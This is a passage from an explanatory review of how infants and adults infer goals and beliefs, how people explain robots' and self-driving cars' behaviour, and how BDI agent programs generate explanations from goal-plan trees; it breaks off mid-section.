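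These findings have held up fairly well. In an experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when an animated figure took a needless detour to an object. The data were over 300 times as probable if infants expect the direct path as if they don't. However, this experiment was only a check for the main study, which tested whether infants understand helping as making things easier for someone else and found no sign that they do. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, reports that infants of six to eight months looked longer at a hand that moved objects out of the way unnecessarily than at an arm that bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Infants this age seem to have firmer expectations about efficiency than about how arms can bend.

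None of this requires the infant to think about minds. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate this with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "To get to the other side" refers to a future state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to the chicken's present state of mind. An infant needs only the first kind of explanation to expect the straight path. She has to relate the movement, the obstacle and the place where the movement ends, and assume that the agent takes the most efficient way there.

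Such an infant could not explain why Maria would take the river road while the bridge was open, because nothing in the real world justifies the detour. Explaining it requires understanding that Maria believes the bridge is closed. Csibra and Gergely propose that children come to understand beliefs and desires by moving obstacles and goals into the agent's mind, so that they can keep treating the agent as rational even when she is mistaken or pretending. They compare this to the invention of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take square roots of negative numbers. Understanding other minds also lets people change what others do by telling them things, without having to physically block their way.

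Infants may already understand a goal such as "to get to the other side" as a desire, and Csibra and Gergely admitted that they could not rule this out. They suggested testing autistic children, who have particular difficulty with tasks about mental states. If these children could still understand the jumping circle's goal, understanding goals would not depend on understanding minds. Nobody had run that test when they wrote. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds are sensitive to an actor's false belief, but other researchers think that learned associations between people, objects and places could explain the result. The evidence is clearer for preschoolers, who explain what people do by what they want, think and know (Phillips, 2002). So there is strong evidence that people understand goals in their first year, and considerably weaker evidence that they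 understand beliefs that early.

### Pointy rocks and hurried scientists

Young children also see purposes where there is no agent. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked children to choose between explanations of natural things, such as why some rocks are pointy. Many preferred an answer like "so that animals wouldn't sit on them" to one about bits of material piling up over time. Kelemen (1999) then tried to change this preference by first describing the physical process that forms such things, but only the fourth graders shifted at all.

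Most educated adults deny that rocks exist for a purpose, and Kelemen wanted to know whether they had outgrown the idea or merely learned to suppress it. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, found that unschooled Romani adults in Romania accepted purposes for non-living nature more often than their schooled peers did. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) describes a test in which highly educated people had to judge such explanations quickly. Rottman (2017) reports that physicists, chemists, geologists and humanities professors all accepted more false purposes when they had to hurry. The idea is that people in a hurry have no time to suppress their first thought.

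But hurried people make all kinds of mistakes. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022) asked 273 people to judge statements true or false, and gave some of them only 3.2 seconds for each. Among those who met the usual criteria for inclusion, hurried participants accepted 55 per cent of statements like "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", compared with 38 per cent for the others. They also accepted more plain falsehoods, such as the claim that houses have doorbells to make dogs bark (14 per cent against 5). The second increase was larger relative to the spread of scores (1.03 standard deviations against 0.79). A study with students gave a similar result.

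In percentage points, however, the increase was about twice as large for purposes in nature as for the falsehoods, so the comparison depends on the choice of scale. The response times are harder to dismiss. People with no time limit took about 4.4 seconds on average to accept a purpose and about 4.5 to reject one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If "yes" were everyone's first thought and "no" required an effort to suppress it, rejections should have taken noticeably longer. The evidence from hurried adults is therefore weak. The evidence from children is better, but a child can think rocks are pointy for a purpose without thinking that they want anything. Kelemen proposes that children first understand that people make things for a purpose, and then extend this idea to nature.

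### The same end by another route

In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Fritz Heider argued that goals deserve attention because intentional action shows equifinality, meaning that the agent reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change. William James had made much the same point in 1890 by contrasting iron filings with Romeo. The filings stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, while Romeo soon finds a way over the wall between him and Juliet.

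A goal is worth knowing because it stays the same while behaviour varies. If the river floods, a colleague who knows only that Maria takes the river road cannot predict what she will do, but one who knows that she wants to be at work by nine can guess that she will try the bridge, or the bus if the bridge is closed too. Infants may already use goals in this way. According to *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, infants who have seen an agent approach an object efficiently expect the agent to keep pursuing that object even after new ones appear.

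The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2010 that thinking about goals or functions also changes what people count as a cause. Suppose a guard unlocks a gate and Maria rides through. Her arrival depends on the guard, because she would not have got there otherwise, but he hasn't pushed her bicycle. When Lombrozo's participants thought of an event in terms of its goal or function, they judged causes mostly by this sort of dependence and paid little attention to physical contact. When they thought about the mechanism, both mattered. This makes sense if people have equifinality in mind, because someone who expects Maria to get to work one way or another has little need to know how force passed from one thing to the next.

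Goals are a poor basis for predicting rigid behaviour. Someone who says that a fly wants to get out of the room will expect it to leave by the open door, but may watch it hit the window beside the door for an hour. A description of how flies respond to light would have led to a better prediction, even though most people would first say that the fly "wants to get out".

### Working backwards from a step

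An observer sees what someone does and has to infer the goal. The Bayesian model of mind-reading treats this as a calculation with probabilities:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal and belief, given what he did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first term is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would do this, and the second is the prior, which is how likely that goal and belief were before the observer saw the action. The observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate pair of goal and belief, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

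Suppose a man gets up from his desk. From experience, a colleague thinks there is a 0.7 chance he is going to the kitchen, on the left, and a 0.3 chance he is going to the shop, on the right. He takes a step to the right. People going to the shop do this with probability 0.9, and people going to the kitchen with probability 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the shop and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the kitchen. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.34 gives about 0.79, so the shop is now much more likely than the kitchen. A second, equally informative step to the right would raise the shop's probability to about 0.97. But if the left-hand door were locked and he had to start out to the right for either destination, the step would be equally probable for both goals and the shop's probability would stay at 0.3.

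The observer also has to consider what the man believes to work out what he wants, and the same calculation can include this. Suppose the man is new, and the 0.7 probability that he wants the kitchen is made up of 0.6 that he wants it and knows where it is, and 0.1 that he wants it but thinks it is next to the shop. If he is mistaken, he would step right with probability 0.9. Multiplying the probability of each case by the probability of a step right gives 0.06 if he knows where the kitchen is, 0.09 if he is mistaken, and 0.27 if he wants the shop. After dividing each by their total, the probability that he wants the shop falls to about 0.64, and there is about a 0.21 chance that he wants the kitchen and is going the wrong way.

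Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a fuller version in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* and compared it with people's judgements. Their model includes what the agent can see from where he stands and how this changes his beliefs. In the model, he usually picks the best action available, and every step takes a little effort.

In one of their animations, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, then turns back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the animation. An observer who inferred his goal only from where he ended up would have said that he wanted Korean food.

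Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. In a second experiment, 176 people saw a path but not the food carts, and had to infer from the agent's search where the carts were. The researchers compared their full model with one that used only motion cues, such as movement towards or away from a truck, and with two cut-down versions of their own. The correlations between the models' predictions and people's average judgements were as follows:

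| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Agent's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Effort costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The full model clearly did best on desires. The motion cues did equally well on beliefs, though Baker and colleagues point out that the cues' predictions fell into two clumps with little variation inside either. The cues also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted ten weights to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second, but only one parameter for the full model. The results on the hidden carts are perhaps the best evidence. Nobody asked those participants about minds, but the model that accounted for what the agent had seen and wanted predicted their answers much better.

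The test was fairly easy for the theory to pass, however. The researchers left out five other scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way. They also supplied the list of possible goals and beliefs, whereas someone watching a stranger has to think of the possibilities herself. Baker and colleagues claim to have described what people compute, and leave open how they do it. They tested only adults, and say the ability need not be innate. They add that people may assume others are rational when they aren't. In that case, an observer could follow the formula perfectly and still be wrong about the person.

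### Instinct, imagination or stories

The Bayesian model is compatible with several views about where the ability comes from. These views make different predictions about what happens when people meet an agent unlike any they know.

One view is that people have a theory of how minds work. If this theory is innate, or grows from an innate bias, the right kind of movement should be enough to trigger it, whatever the agent looks like. Csibra holds a similar view about goals, and predicts that young infants will attribute them to animated shapes as readily as to humans. If children instead learn the theory by watching people, they should extend it to other things later, and more readily the more those things resemble people. The infant studies support Csibra's prediction. Surian and Geraci list experiments in which infants reasoned about the goals of a box, a flat disk and a shapeless furry object,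 and Csibra and Gergely got their result even after removing cues such as self-propelled movement. But infants can learn a good deal in nine months, so these experiments can't show that the bias is innate.

Philosophers such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman have argued since the 1980s that people need no theory of how minds work to understand others, because they can simulate them. An observer imagines being in the other person's position, sees what she would decide, and attributes that decision to him. On this view, she should do worst with agents whose senses and needs are very different from hers, and she should wrongly assume that they are like her, for example by expecting a bat to avoid the dark. The forehead experiment fits this view, since infants know what it is like to have their hands full. The jumping circle fits it less well, since few nine-month-olds can walk, let alone jump.

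The philosopher Daniel Hutto thinks children learn to explain actions by reasons through stories that adults tell and discuss with them. A child who hears why Little Red Riding Hood knocked on the door learns how a belief and a desire combine to make someone act. People would then understand an unfamiliar agent best when they can fit it into a familiar plot, as Heider and Simmel's students did with their villain and sweethearts. Hutto accepts that infants respond to goals. His proposal can't explain this and isn't meant to, because he reserves the term "folk psychology" for explanations that combine beliefs and desires into reasons. If the evidence that infants understand beliefs is as uncertain as it looks, his account remains a serious candidate for explaining how children come to understand them.

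Folk psychology may differ from place to place, as stories do. The psychologist Angeline Lillard reviewed anthropological work in 1998 and concluded that people in different cultures vary considerably in how much they refer to minds when they explain behaviour. In parts of the Pacific, people are reluctant to speculate about what others privately think. On her account, adults from different cultures should explain the same unfamiliar agent's behaviour differently, some by its wishes and others by the situation, its social role or a spirit. People who avoid talking about motives may still predict one another's actions well, so this variation is stronger evidence about how people explain behaviour than about how they predict it.

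The remaining possibility is that goals are good summaries. "It is trying to get out" covers dozens of movements in six words. If people use goals only because they are brief, they should be willing to describe any agent this way, however alien, as long as its behaviour is complicated and tends towards some end. They should also stop once an equally short physical description is available. After hearing an account of how rocks form, the fourth graders in Kelemen's experiment moved slightly away from purposes, but the younger children still preferred them. This suggests that brevity is not the only attraction, unless the younger children found the geology hard to follow.

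## How people explain what machines do

Unlike Heider and Simmel's large triangle, a robot has motors, sensors and a program. Most people know this, so they can explain what a robot does either by its goals or by its workings. To study which kind of explanation people choose, researchers have shown them robots and cars, then either collected their explanations or asked them to rate explanations written in advance.

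### A robot burns a cake

Thellman and colleagues showed Swedish-speaking students eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, each with a one-line description. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional each behaviour was, how much Ellis controlled it, and how desirable it was. They then rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, a disposition, a temporary state and an uncontrollable event. These came from the theory, a rival to Malle's, that sorts both behaviour and explanations into seven categories.

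On average, the students thought the robot acted as intentionally as the woman (4.16 against 4.14). They also found most causes about equally plausible for both. Twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and nine of those concerned goals or dispositions. These are the average plausibility ratings for the two:

| What Ellis does | Goal: woman | Goal: robot | Disposition: woman | Disposition: robot |
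|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mops the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Gets a tip from the guests | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Is happy to be in the kitchen | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Lies about having cooked dinner | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Is frustrated over cooking | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

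The students found a goal a better explanation of the fantastic cake when the woman had made it than when the robot had. For the burnt cake, the broken glass and the frustration, they found a goal a better explanation for the robot than for the woman. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may think robots are more inclined to behave badly on purpose. A simpler possibility is that the students were less sure what to say about a robot and so gave ratings nearer the middle of the scale. All four ratings were nearer the middle for the robot, and on every question the students agreed with one another slightly less about the robot than about the woman.

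The ratings for dispositions were lower for the robot in all eight cases, significantly so in five, and uncertainty doesn't explain the difference. The students may have thought that a robot has no stable character, or that its character has little effect on what it does. But the Swedish word in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so they may have been reluctant to say that a robot has a personality.

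The students also thought the robot had somewhat less control over its behaviour than the human (4.08 against 4.61). The gap was widest for lying and being happy. The robot's clunky fingers don't seem to have lowered its rating for breaking the glass. Thellman and colleagues don't explain this pattern. Perhaps the students supposed that somebody had programmed the robot to lie.

Participants couldn't answer that somebody had programmed the robot to act as it did, because that was not among the seven causes. The descriptions also implied knowledge and intentions. Anyone who accepts that "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" has already accepted that Ellis knows who cooked it and means to hide the fact. The study is good evidence that people find goals an acceptable explanation of what a humanoid robot does, but it can't show whether they would choose that explanation over a mechanical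 one.

### Curiosity or calibration?

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked 106 Italian speakers to compare mechanical and mental explanations of a robot's behaviour. They made 34 short photo stories in which a humanoid robot called iCub grasps, points or looks at things, sometimes with people present. Below each story was a slider between two sentences. One explained iCub's behaviour mechanically, for example by its calibration or a malfunction, and the other by a mental state such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved the slider towards the sentence they found more plausible.

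On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), the average was 40.73. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is significantly above zero, but almost any pattern of answers would produce such a result, since an average near zero requires almost everyone to choose the mechanical extreme almost every time. The spread of the answers is more informative. People tended to move the slider well towards one end or the other, so the average near the middle mostly reflects disagreement rather than indifference. Of the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Age, sex and education made no detectable difference.

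Average scores also varied greatly by story, from 10 for the most mechanical to 78 for the most mental. Marchesi and colleagues report that it made no difference whether iCub was alone or with people, but they tested whether people's answers to similar stories rose and fell together, and did not compare the average scores. Their published scores average 54 for the 11 stories with one person and 35 for the 21 with none. That difference looks substantial, though the two stories with two people averaged only 29. Each story also had its own pair of sentences, so something other than the person's presence may have produced the gap.

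The sentences are the weak point of the study. Before it began, 14 philosophy graduates rated them without knowing that they were about a robot. On a scale from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, so the researchers rewrote 15 of the pairs. If the mechanistic sentence describes a picture badly, people will move the slider towards the mentalistic one whatever they think about robots, so the figure of 41 partly depends on how well the researchers wrote the sentences.

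There is also no human score to compare with iCub's. Marchesi and colleagues tried the questionnaire with a person in iCub's place, but participants found the questionnaire very strange and thought the person seemed robotic. This is unsurprising, since people don't normally explain a person's movements by the calibration of motors.

Thellman's students, who could not choose a mechanical explanation, treated the robot almost like a person, while Marchesi's participants could choose one and leaned towards it. In an earlier experiment by Brian Fiala and colleagues, people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the box's location, and they preferred the description that did not mention a mental state. These results suggest that people are willing to explain a robot by its mental states but not committed to doing so, and that their answers depend heavily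 on the other options they are given.

### In their own words

One way around this problem is to let people explain a robot's behaviour however they like. De Graaf and Malle (2019) did this in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* and analysed the explanations. They were testing the premise of their 2017 proposal that machines should explain themselves as people do. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite the result as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. These tools include choosing between causes and reasons, choosing between beliefs and desires, and deciding whether to include words like "she thought".

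Studying how people describe robots has an advantage over asking them outright whether robots have minds. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) note that a person may describe a robot's behaviour as if the robot had a mind, then deny that it has one. They think direct questions confuse people, who can't tell whether the researcher is asking about a useful way of talking or about what robots are really like.

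But an explanation's wording can be harder to interpret when it is about a robot. Suppose someone says that a delivery robot turned round because the corridor was blocked. Malle would count the same words about Maria as a belief, since the blockage could not be her reason unless she knew about it. The robot's sensors must also have detected the blockage for it to turn. But a thermostat must detect the cold to switch the heating on, and few people who say it did so because the room was cold are thinking about its beliefs. The sentence about the robot therefore doesn't show whether the speaker is giving the robot's reason or just the cause of its movement.

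People seem to ascribe some mental states to robots more readily than others, although Thellman and Ziemke found little agreement in the research on which ones. In 2007, Heather Gray and colleagues found that people attributed memory, planning and thought to robots, but not fear, pain or pleasure. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery concluded in 2010 that people were willing to say that a robot sees red, which is also an experience, and withheld only states that feel good or bad, such as pain and anger. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan found in 2013 that people's willingness to ascribe mental states also depended on the robot's described purpose. An explanation of a delivery robot's detour needs only a goal and some information about the corridor, so it doesn't require the states people are least willing to ascribe.

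### Fourteen short drives

The driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues used both methods, with some people writing explanations and others rating them. The 54 writers, all from the United States, each watched seven of 14 animations, which showed the road from above and lasted 5 to 15 seconds. In one, a blue car slows down for a right turn at a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another, the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child comes out from behind a truck. The researchers told the writers where the blue car was going. They called it a "self-driving car" throughout for half the writers and only a "car" for the other half.

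After each film, the researchers asked the writers to describe what the car did, then made three more requests, each meant to produce a different type of explanation. The table shows a highly rated answer to each request for the film with the crossing. Ratings are out of 5.

| Type of explanation | What the researchers asked for | Answer, in brief | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Why the car took these actions over others "to reach its goal" | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
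| Mechanistic | How the car "was influenced" to take these actions | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the right-angled turn made it slow down | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

A counterfactual explanation describes how things could have turned out differently. Writers often combined the types, so they were less distinct in practice than in the table. Raters judged that 73 per cent of the 986 answers to these three requests contained at least two types.

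Writers also mentioned purposes without being asked. Gyevnar and colleagues searched the 361 plain descriptions for phrases such as "in order to" and found them in 138, or 38 per cent. They conclude that people naturally take the intentional stance even when they are only describing behaviour. However, the most common phrase was "wait to", in its various forms, and "the car waited for the pedestrians to cross" is a fairly neutral report, so the true proportion of descriptions that mention a purpose is probably lower.

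The 382 raters each watched one film and judged 13 explanations of it, after a short lesson on the types of explanation. They rated separately how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, about other road users, and about the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated whether it was detailed enough, satisfying and complete. These last three ratings nearly always agreed, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. Raters also judged whether each explanation helped them know when to trust the car.

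The answers to the teleological and mechanistic requests both scored higher than the counterfactual ones, by nearly the same amount (0.09 and 0.10). So asking writers about the car's goal did not produce better explanations than asking what had influenced it. Of the features raters judged, how much they thought an explanation was about goals best predicted a high score, whichever request the writer had answered. Raters also preferred explanations that were longer, cited more causes, or said more about other road users and the road.

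This is a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave about the same explanation. Someone who likes an explanation may judge all of it generously and so see more purpose in it than a critic would. A firmer test would add a goal to some existing explanations at random and see whether their ratings went up.

### How the questions shaped the answers

The task put the counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage. For the teleological and mechanistic explanations, writers had to explain what the car had done. For the counterfactual ones, they had to imagine a different scene, and were told that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. Raters then judged how well each result explained why the car "behaved as it did". One writer answered that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. This scored 2.13, as expected for an answer to a different question.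 Some writers also struggled to think of any change that would have stopped the car from slowing down for a sharp bend.

Gyevnar and colleagues deliberately asked for counterfactuals that change the cause, such as "If the pedestrians hadn't been crossing, the car wouldn't have stopped." This form leaves out the car's purpose. Changing the action instead makes the purpose obvious, as in "If the car hadn't stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." The researchers chose the first form because it is hard to read as a statement of purpose. They wanted to know whether people would like it less, and on average people did. But this is not evidence against counterfactual explanations in general, because the second form might have done as well as any statement of a goal.

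Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found the opposite in 2023. Their participants saw a program decide whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, and were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement that 5 units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals suit simple rules, while people see complex systems such as self-driving cars as agents and want to hear about their purposes. They may be right, but complexity isn't the only difference between the studies, because Celar and Byrne supplied neat, finished sentences, whereas Gyevnar's raters read whatever 54 members of the public had typed.

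Gyevnar and colleagues found no detectable difference between explanations by writers who had read "self-driving car" and those by writers who had read "car", either in quality or in how much purpose raters saw in them. A Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference. They conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to autonomous vehicles.

But only the writers received different versions. The raters' questions about quality always referred to "the self-driving car", so no rater judged an explanation as being about a human driver. The writers who read "car" also had to assume that someone was driving it. People often say that a car stopped to let somebody cross when they mean that its driver did, and calling the car self-driving evidently doesn't stop them from speaking this way. The study doesn't show whether the same explanation would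 satisfy people equally for a human driver and for a machine.

### Saying it and meaning it

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says the car took the back road because it thought the main road was closed. She may mean this literally, or she may be using "thought" as shorthand for whatever the software had recorded about the main road. She may be playing along with a fiction, as people do with cartoon characters, or she may never have considered whether cars think. She would say the same sentence and leave the slider in Marchesi's questionnaire in the same position in every case, so neither response would distinguish these possibilities.

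Thellman and Ziemke separate the question of which mental states people ascribe to robots from the question of whether people believe that robots have minds. They know of no evidence that such beliefs affect how well people predict robots' behaviour, and don't see why they would. They seem to dismiss the possibility too quickly, at least for cars. A passenger who takes a car's "caution" literally may expect it to be careful around anything fragile, including things its designers never thought of. Someone who treats the word as shorthand for a rule about cyclists would expect the car only to keep its distance from cyclists, so the two could make different predictions about how it will behave near a horse.

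It is also hard to ascribe a belief to something without believing anything about it. If the passenger sincerely says that the car knows about the road closure and stops looking for a way to warn it, she believes at least that the car has that information. She can believe this without supposing that the car has conscious experiences.

Researchers have looked for brain activity that might show whether people treat robots as agents, and the results conflict. Thierry Chaminade and colleagues argued in 2012 that the brain activity associated with taking the intentional stance is absent when people interact with an artificial agent. But Thellman and colleagues also cite experiments on the mirror system, brain areas that respond both when a person performs an action and when they see someone else perform it. These areas respond similarly to a human and a robot grasping a wine glass by the stem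 or putting the lid on a salt jar.

Thellman and colleagues point out that Chaminade's participants were playing rock-paper-scissors, a very simple game. It may not give people much reason to wonder what a machine is thinking. Thellman and Ziemke also object that the experiment manipulated what players believed their opponent was, so it can't by itself settle which mental states players would have used to explain its moves. The two kinds of evidence may also be compatible. Seeing that a hand is reaching for a glass requires recognising a goal, which infants can do before their first birthday, whereas a player trying to outguess an opponent has to consider what it expects her to do. People could easily see a goal in a robot's movements without considering what the robot expects of them.

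### What did the robot see?

Maria's colleagues could assume that she had seen roughly what they would have seen from her bicycle, but people can't assume this about a robot. It may have no camera behind what look like eyes, and it may have a sensor that detects objects in the dark. People may therefore have difficulty working out what a robot perceives, which Thellman and de Graaf call the "perceptual belief problem". Someone can be right that a robot acts on its information, and right about its goal, but still give a false explanation because she is wrong about what information it had.

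In the film with the crossing, for example, the researchers designed the blue car to slow down because a building blocks its view, and to notice the pedestrians only once the view is clear. Viewers see the scene from above, so they have to work out what would be hidden from the car. The mechanistic explanation in the table, which raters gave 4.78 out of 5, is that the car slowed down because the turn was a right angle, with no mention of the building. So one of the best-liked explanations apparently missed the researchers' intended reason for the car slowing down.

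No software was making decisions in the car, so strictly speaking that answer can't be false of it. The researchers animated the blue car, and Marchesi and colleagues photographed staged scenes with iCub and edited some of the pictures. This let both teams show everyone the same behaviour, but it also means we can't tell from the ratings whether people explain real machines accurately.

Thellman and Ziemke propose using a false-belief task, which psychologists first used with children, to measure people's mistakes about what a robot believes. A participant and a robot both see where an object is. Somebody then moves the object while the robot can't see it, and the participant has to predict where the robot will look. She can get this right only by keeping track of what the robot has and hasn't perceived. If the robot also knows where the object is, a correct prediction is weak evidence that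 she is tracking the robot's beliefs, because she could be relying on her own knowledge.

Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment with 155 people and a humanoid robot called Pepper. In a video, a person distracts Pepper and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot is looking away. Nineteen per cent of the participants attributed what Pepper did next to a belief that the person was trying to deceive it. This is a belief about somebody else's mind, but robots arguably form beliefs only about things such as balls and cups. In a later negotiation over how to divide resources, the participants who had attributed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it.

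Four in five participants did not make this mistake. The link with the negotiation is only a correlation, and people who expect a lot of robots may differ from the others in other ways too. Still, the link suggests that a mistaken explanation can have consequences. For example, someone who thinks a robot can detect a trick might not warn it about one.

### Machines that talk

The robots and cars in these experiments mostly moved about without speaking, so people had to infer the machines' goals from their behavior. People may be quicker to treat a voice assistant or a chatbot as an agent because it answers in sentences. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that people switch between ways of understanding the same phone. Its owner may ask the voice assistant why it is so stupid when it gets an answer wrong, but when the phone beeps, she thinks only that it is designed to beep when a message arrives.

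A language model can attribute beliefs to itself in sentences such as "I thought you meant the other file", which makes it harder to find out what a user ascribes to it. If she later says that the model thought she meant the other file, she may be giving her own explanation or repeating the model's. Researchers who study people's wording would need to separate the two, perhaps by asking users for an explanation before the model gives one.

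The perceptual belief problem also remains, although the model has no camera whose view the user could misjudge. She has to guess whether it can still use what she typed yesterday, whether it has received all of a long document, and whether it can look things up. If she assumes it has read a whole attachment when it received only the first pages, she may blame a bad summary on carelessness and ask it to try harder instead of sending the rest of the file.

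A user has to guess what a model is good at. Someone who can explain a difficult proof can usually do the easier steps in it, so it is reasonable to infer one ability from the other in a person. That inference depends on how people learn, and a model trained differently need not have both abilities. To find out whether users can predict a model's failures, researchers therefore have to ask them to predict particular answers and check those predictions, rather than rely on how readily users say that the model knows or understands something.

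## How a program can build an explanation from its goals and beliefs

Anyone who explains a robot's behavior by watching it has to guess what it detected and what it was trying to do. But if programmers have given the robot explicit goals, and it records which conditions it checked before acting, another program can look up these goals and conditions and build an explanation from them. Most attempts to do this use BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents, which are programs that store all three in explicit data structures.

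An agent's beliefs are the statements it currently treats as true, such as "Ann is in her office". Its desires are goals. Programmers write a library of plans for it, each with a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. When a new goal or some other event matches a plan's trigger, and the agent's beliefs satisfy the plan's condition, the agent can adopt the plan, which then counts as an intention. Some steps may themselves be goals that need their own plans. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, mention applications of such agents from air traffic management to e-health.

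### Three ways to get coffee

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, illustrate their method with Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. He has three options:

| Option | Steps | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | A staff card is available | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | Ann is in her office | Good | None |
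| Shop | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Jo cares most about having real coffee, and the kitchen machine makes only a "coffee-like substance". He cares less about saving money and avoiding a long walk.

A program in Jo's position could store these options as a goal-plan tree. The goal of getting coffee is at the top and branches into the three options, of which the program must choose one. Each option is a more specific goal and branches into steps, which the program carries out in order. One step, getting a staff card, requires another choice, between the agent's own card and a colleague's. Every branch ends in an action, such as paying at the shop. An action can have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the kitchen machine works only if the agent is in the kitchen and has a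 card.

The program works down the tree from the top, picks an option whose condition it believes to be true, and records the actions it performs in a list called a trace. To explain an action, Winikoff and colleagues use a function that takes the tree, the trace and the question "why did you do that?" and returns a set of reasons. A second algorithm turns the reasons into English.

### Reading reasons off the tree

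Suppose the agent went to the shop. It had money and could have borrowed a staff card, but Ann was out.

The function takes the agent's desires from the goals above the action in the tree. It skips any goal that is a choice between options, because the goal below it is more informative. For example, "I wanted coffee from the shop" implies "I wanted coffee".

The function finds beliefs by looking at conditions. Having money was the condition for using the shop, so the explanation includes the agent's belief that it had money. It also includes the belief that Ann was absent, because her absence ruled out her office. The function adds the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except any that the agent brought about itself. For example, getting coffee at the shop requires being at the shop, but the explanation leaves this out because the agent had walked there.

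The function derives valuings from options that were available but that the agent did not choose. The agent could have used the kitchen, so the function adds that the agent preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee. If Ann had been in, the answer would not have included her absence, and the function would have added that the agent preferred the shop to her office.

The function can also explain an action as preparation for a later one. If someone asks why the agent went to the kitchen, the agent can answer that it needed to be there to get coffee. The function counts one action as preparation for another if the first action's postcondition supplies something the second needs and the second can only happen after the first. Without this rule, the agent could explain that it wanted coffee from the kitchen, but not how walking there helped it get the coffee.

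Failed attempts need a separate rule. Suppose Jo sets off for Ann's office, but Ann leaves for a meeting before he arrives. Walking to her office was one step in a sequence, so the whole sequence fails. The failure passes up the tree until it reaches a choice, where Jo can try something else. If he then goes to the shop, the explanation is that he has money, prefers good coffee to bad, and has already tried and failed to get coffee from a pod. A function that used only the successful plan would leave out the trip to Ann's office, which a colleague who had seen him in the corridor might well want explained.

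The English version can also explain a preference. If the agent chose the shop, the program can explain that quality is the most important attribute and the shop has the best coffee. If the agent chose the kitchen, it can explain that the agent accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. These explanations require programmers to record the quality, cost and distance of each option and how much each attribute matters.

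### Simpler recipes

Earlier researchers used fixed patterns. Maaike Harbers, who wrote her doctoral thesis on explaining agents in virtual training, proposed giving the goal and the belief that made the action possible. If Jo had used Ann's machine, the explanation would be that he wanted coffee and Ann was in her room. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, compared three patterns for an agent that makes pancakes. Applied to an agent that has just fetched its own staff card, they would give these answers:

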